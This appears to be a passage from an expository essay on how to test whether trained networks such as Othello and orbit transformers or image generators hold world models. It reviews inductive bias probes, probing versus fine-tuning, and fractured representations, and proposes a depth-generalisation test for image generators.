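A third way to look for a world model is to teach a trained network something new and see how it generalises. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers call this an inductive bias probe, after the term for a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. For Othello, the procedure is as follows:

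1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on a few lists of moves with the labels of the boards they lead to.
3. Have it label other lists, and repeat with new random labels.

A network that generalises from the board should give two lists the same label if they lead to the same board. Over many repetitions, it should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. Each score is a share of pairs:

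respects state = same-board pairs that get the same label

distinguishes state = different-board pairs that get different labels

Both scores matter, since a network that always answers 0 would get a perfect score on the first. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to generalise from the board. Instead, it tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. This doesn't contradict the results of editing Othello-GPT, because a network can use the board to predict moves without using it to learn an unrelated task.

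The best-known test used planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. When a program searched for a formula that fitted them, it found a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on m₁, through a cosine of a cosine, and distance played no part.

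Two replies from 2026 dispute what this shows. The first, *The Observer Effect in World Models* by Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, argues that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and used a linear probe to read the force from the original network without changing its weights. In unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

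Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have known more than it did. In a supernova simulation, where the original network predicted badly, a linear probe for energy was off by 140%, but full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18% because the network learned the answer from the new examples. The same could happen with Vision Banana and other generators that researchers retrain to output depth. Still, a linear probe doesn't replace the test that Vafa and colleagues proposed, because it shows that information about force is available in the network, but not that the network would use it when learning something new.

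The second reply is that the orbit network may have learned a different world model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which the network treated as unrelated symbols, so its internal map of space was poor. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits with ordinary numbers as coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the size and shape of the planet's ellipse, which Kepler used to describe orbits, almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true.

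The result for two positions is partly trivial. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

so any network that predicts the next position accurately from the last two must produce something very close to the acceleration. The result for ellipses is more interesting, because that network made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one. It had a compact and useful model of orbits, but a researcher who tested only for Newton's law would have missed it. An image generator could likewise have a working system of horizons and vanishing points but do badly on a test for three-dimensional coordinates.

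### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Some networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures, including one of a skull.

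The outputs were almost identical, but the networks were organised differently inside. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye and leave the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, such changes tended to distort several features at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because it mixes features that should be independent. They hypothesise that large models may have the same problem.

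The experiment shows that a poorly organised network can draw a correct picture. It is weaker evidence about large image generators, because each network in the experiment had to draw only one picture, and its training did not reward being able to move the jaw. A generator trained on billions of pictures has to draw faces with open and closed mouths, and Zhang and colleagues' proofs suggest that learning many tasks with the same hidden variables can favour a shared representation.

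### An inductive bias probe for image generators

Vafa and colleagues tested their method on sequences, but researchers could also adapt it to pictures. Du and colleagues did something similar when they taught generators to output surface normals from as few as 250 examples. However, tests on ordinary scenes can't show how a generator generalises, because distance and appearance usually lead to the same answer there.

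The test needs a new rule that has two explanations during training and only one afterwards. Researchers could render furnished rooms by computer, so that the true state of every scene is known. The camera would be level, 1.6 metres above the floor, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. They would then fine-tune an image generator on a few dozen pairs of pictures in which every object closer than 6 metres turns red. By the painter's horizon rule, these are also the objects whose bases are more than 267 pixels below the horizon.

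In the test pictures, the camera would be only 0.8 metres above the floor, so the feet of a chair 4 metres away would now be 200 pixels below the horizon. The generator should turn the chair red if it had learned a rule about distance, but not if it had learned one about height in the picture. Unusually small chairs would similarly test whether the rule it had learned was about distance or apparent size. The researchers would repeat the experiment with many arbitrary rules, such as colouring whatever is partly hidden or whatever stands to the left of a lamp as seen from the door.

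Versions of Vafa and colleagues' two scores would also work. If the researchers repainted a room and changed its furniture's materials, the same objects should turn red. If they replaced a nearby chair with a life-size photograph of it on the far wall, the set of objects that turn red should change.

Given the replies about orbits, the researchers should change as few weights as possible during fine-tuning and check that a depth probe still works afterwards. The training rooms should vary in everything except the camera's height, since narrow examples seem to have caused the problem in the orbit experiment. The researchers should also compare the model's answers with several possible rules, including the order of objects from near to far, so that they don't conclude the model has no description of the scene when it has an unexpected one.

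Researchers would need to run the same test on a randomised copy of the generator and on an image-analysis network such as DINOv2. If DINOv2 generalised by distance just as well, the result would show a good representation of pictures, but not anything specific to generating them.

In a last stage, the researchers could test generation by asking the adapted generator to draw new rooms from a prompt, with the same rule for what is red. These rooms would have no true distances, so people or a depth network would have to estimate them. If the generator coloured existing pictures by distance but its own rooms by height in the frame, it could probably analyse depth without using it to compose a scene.
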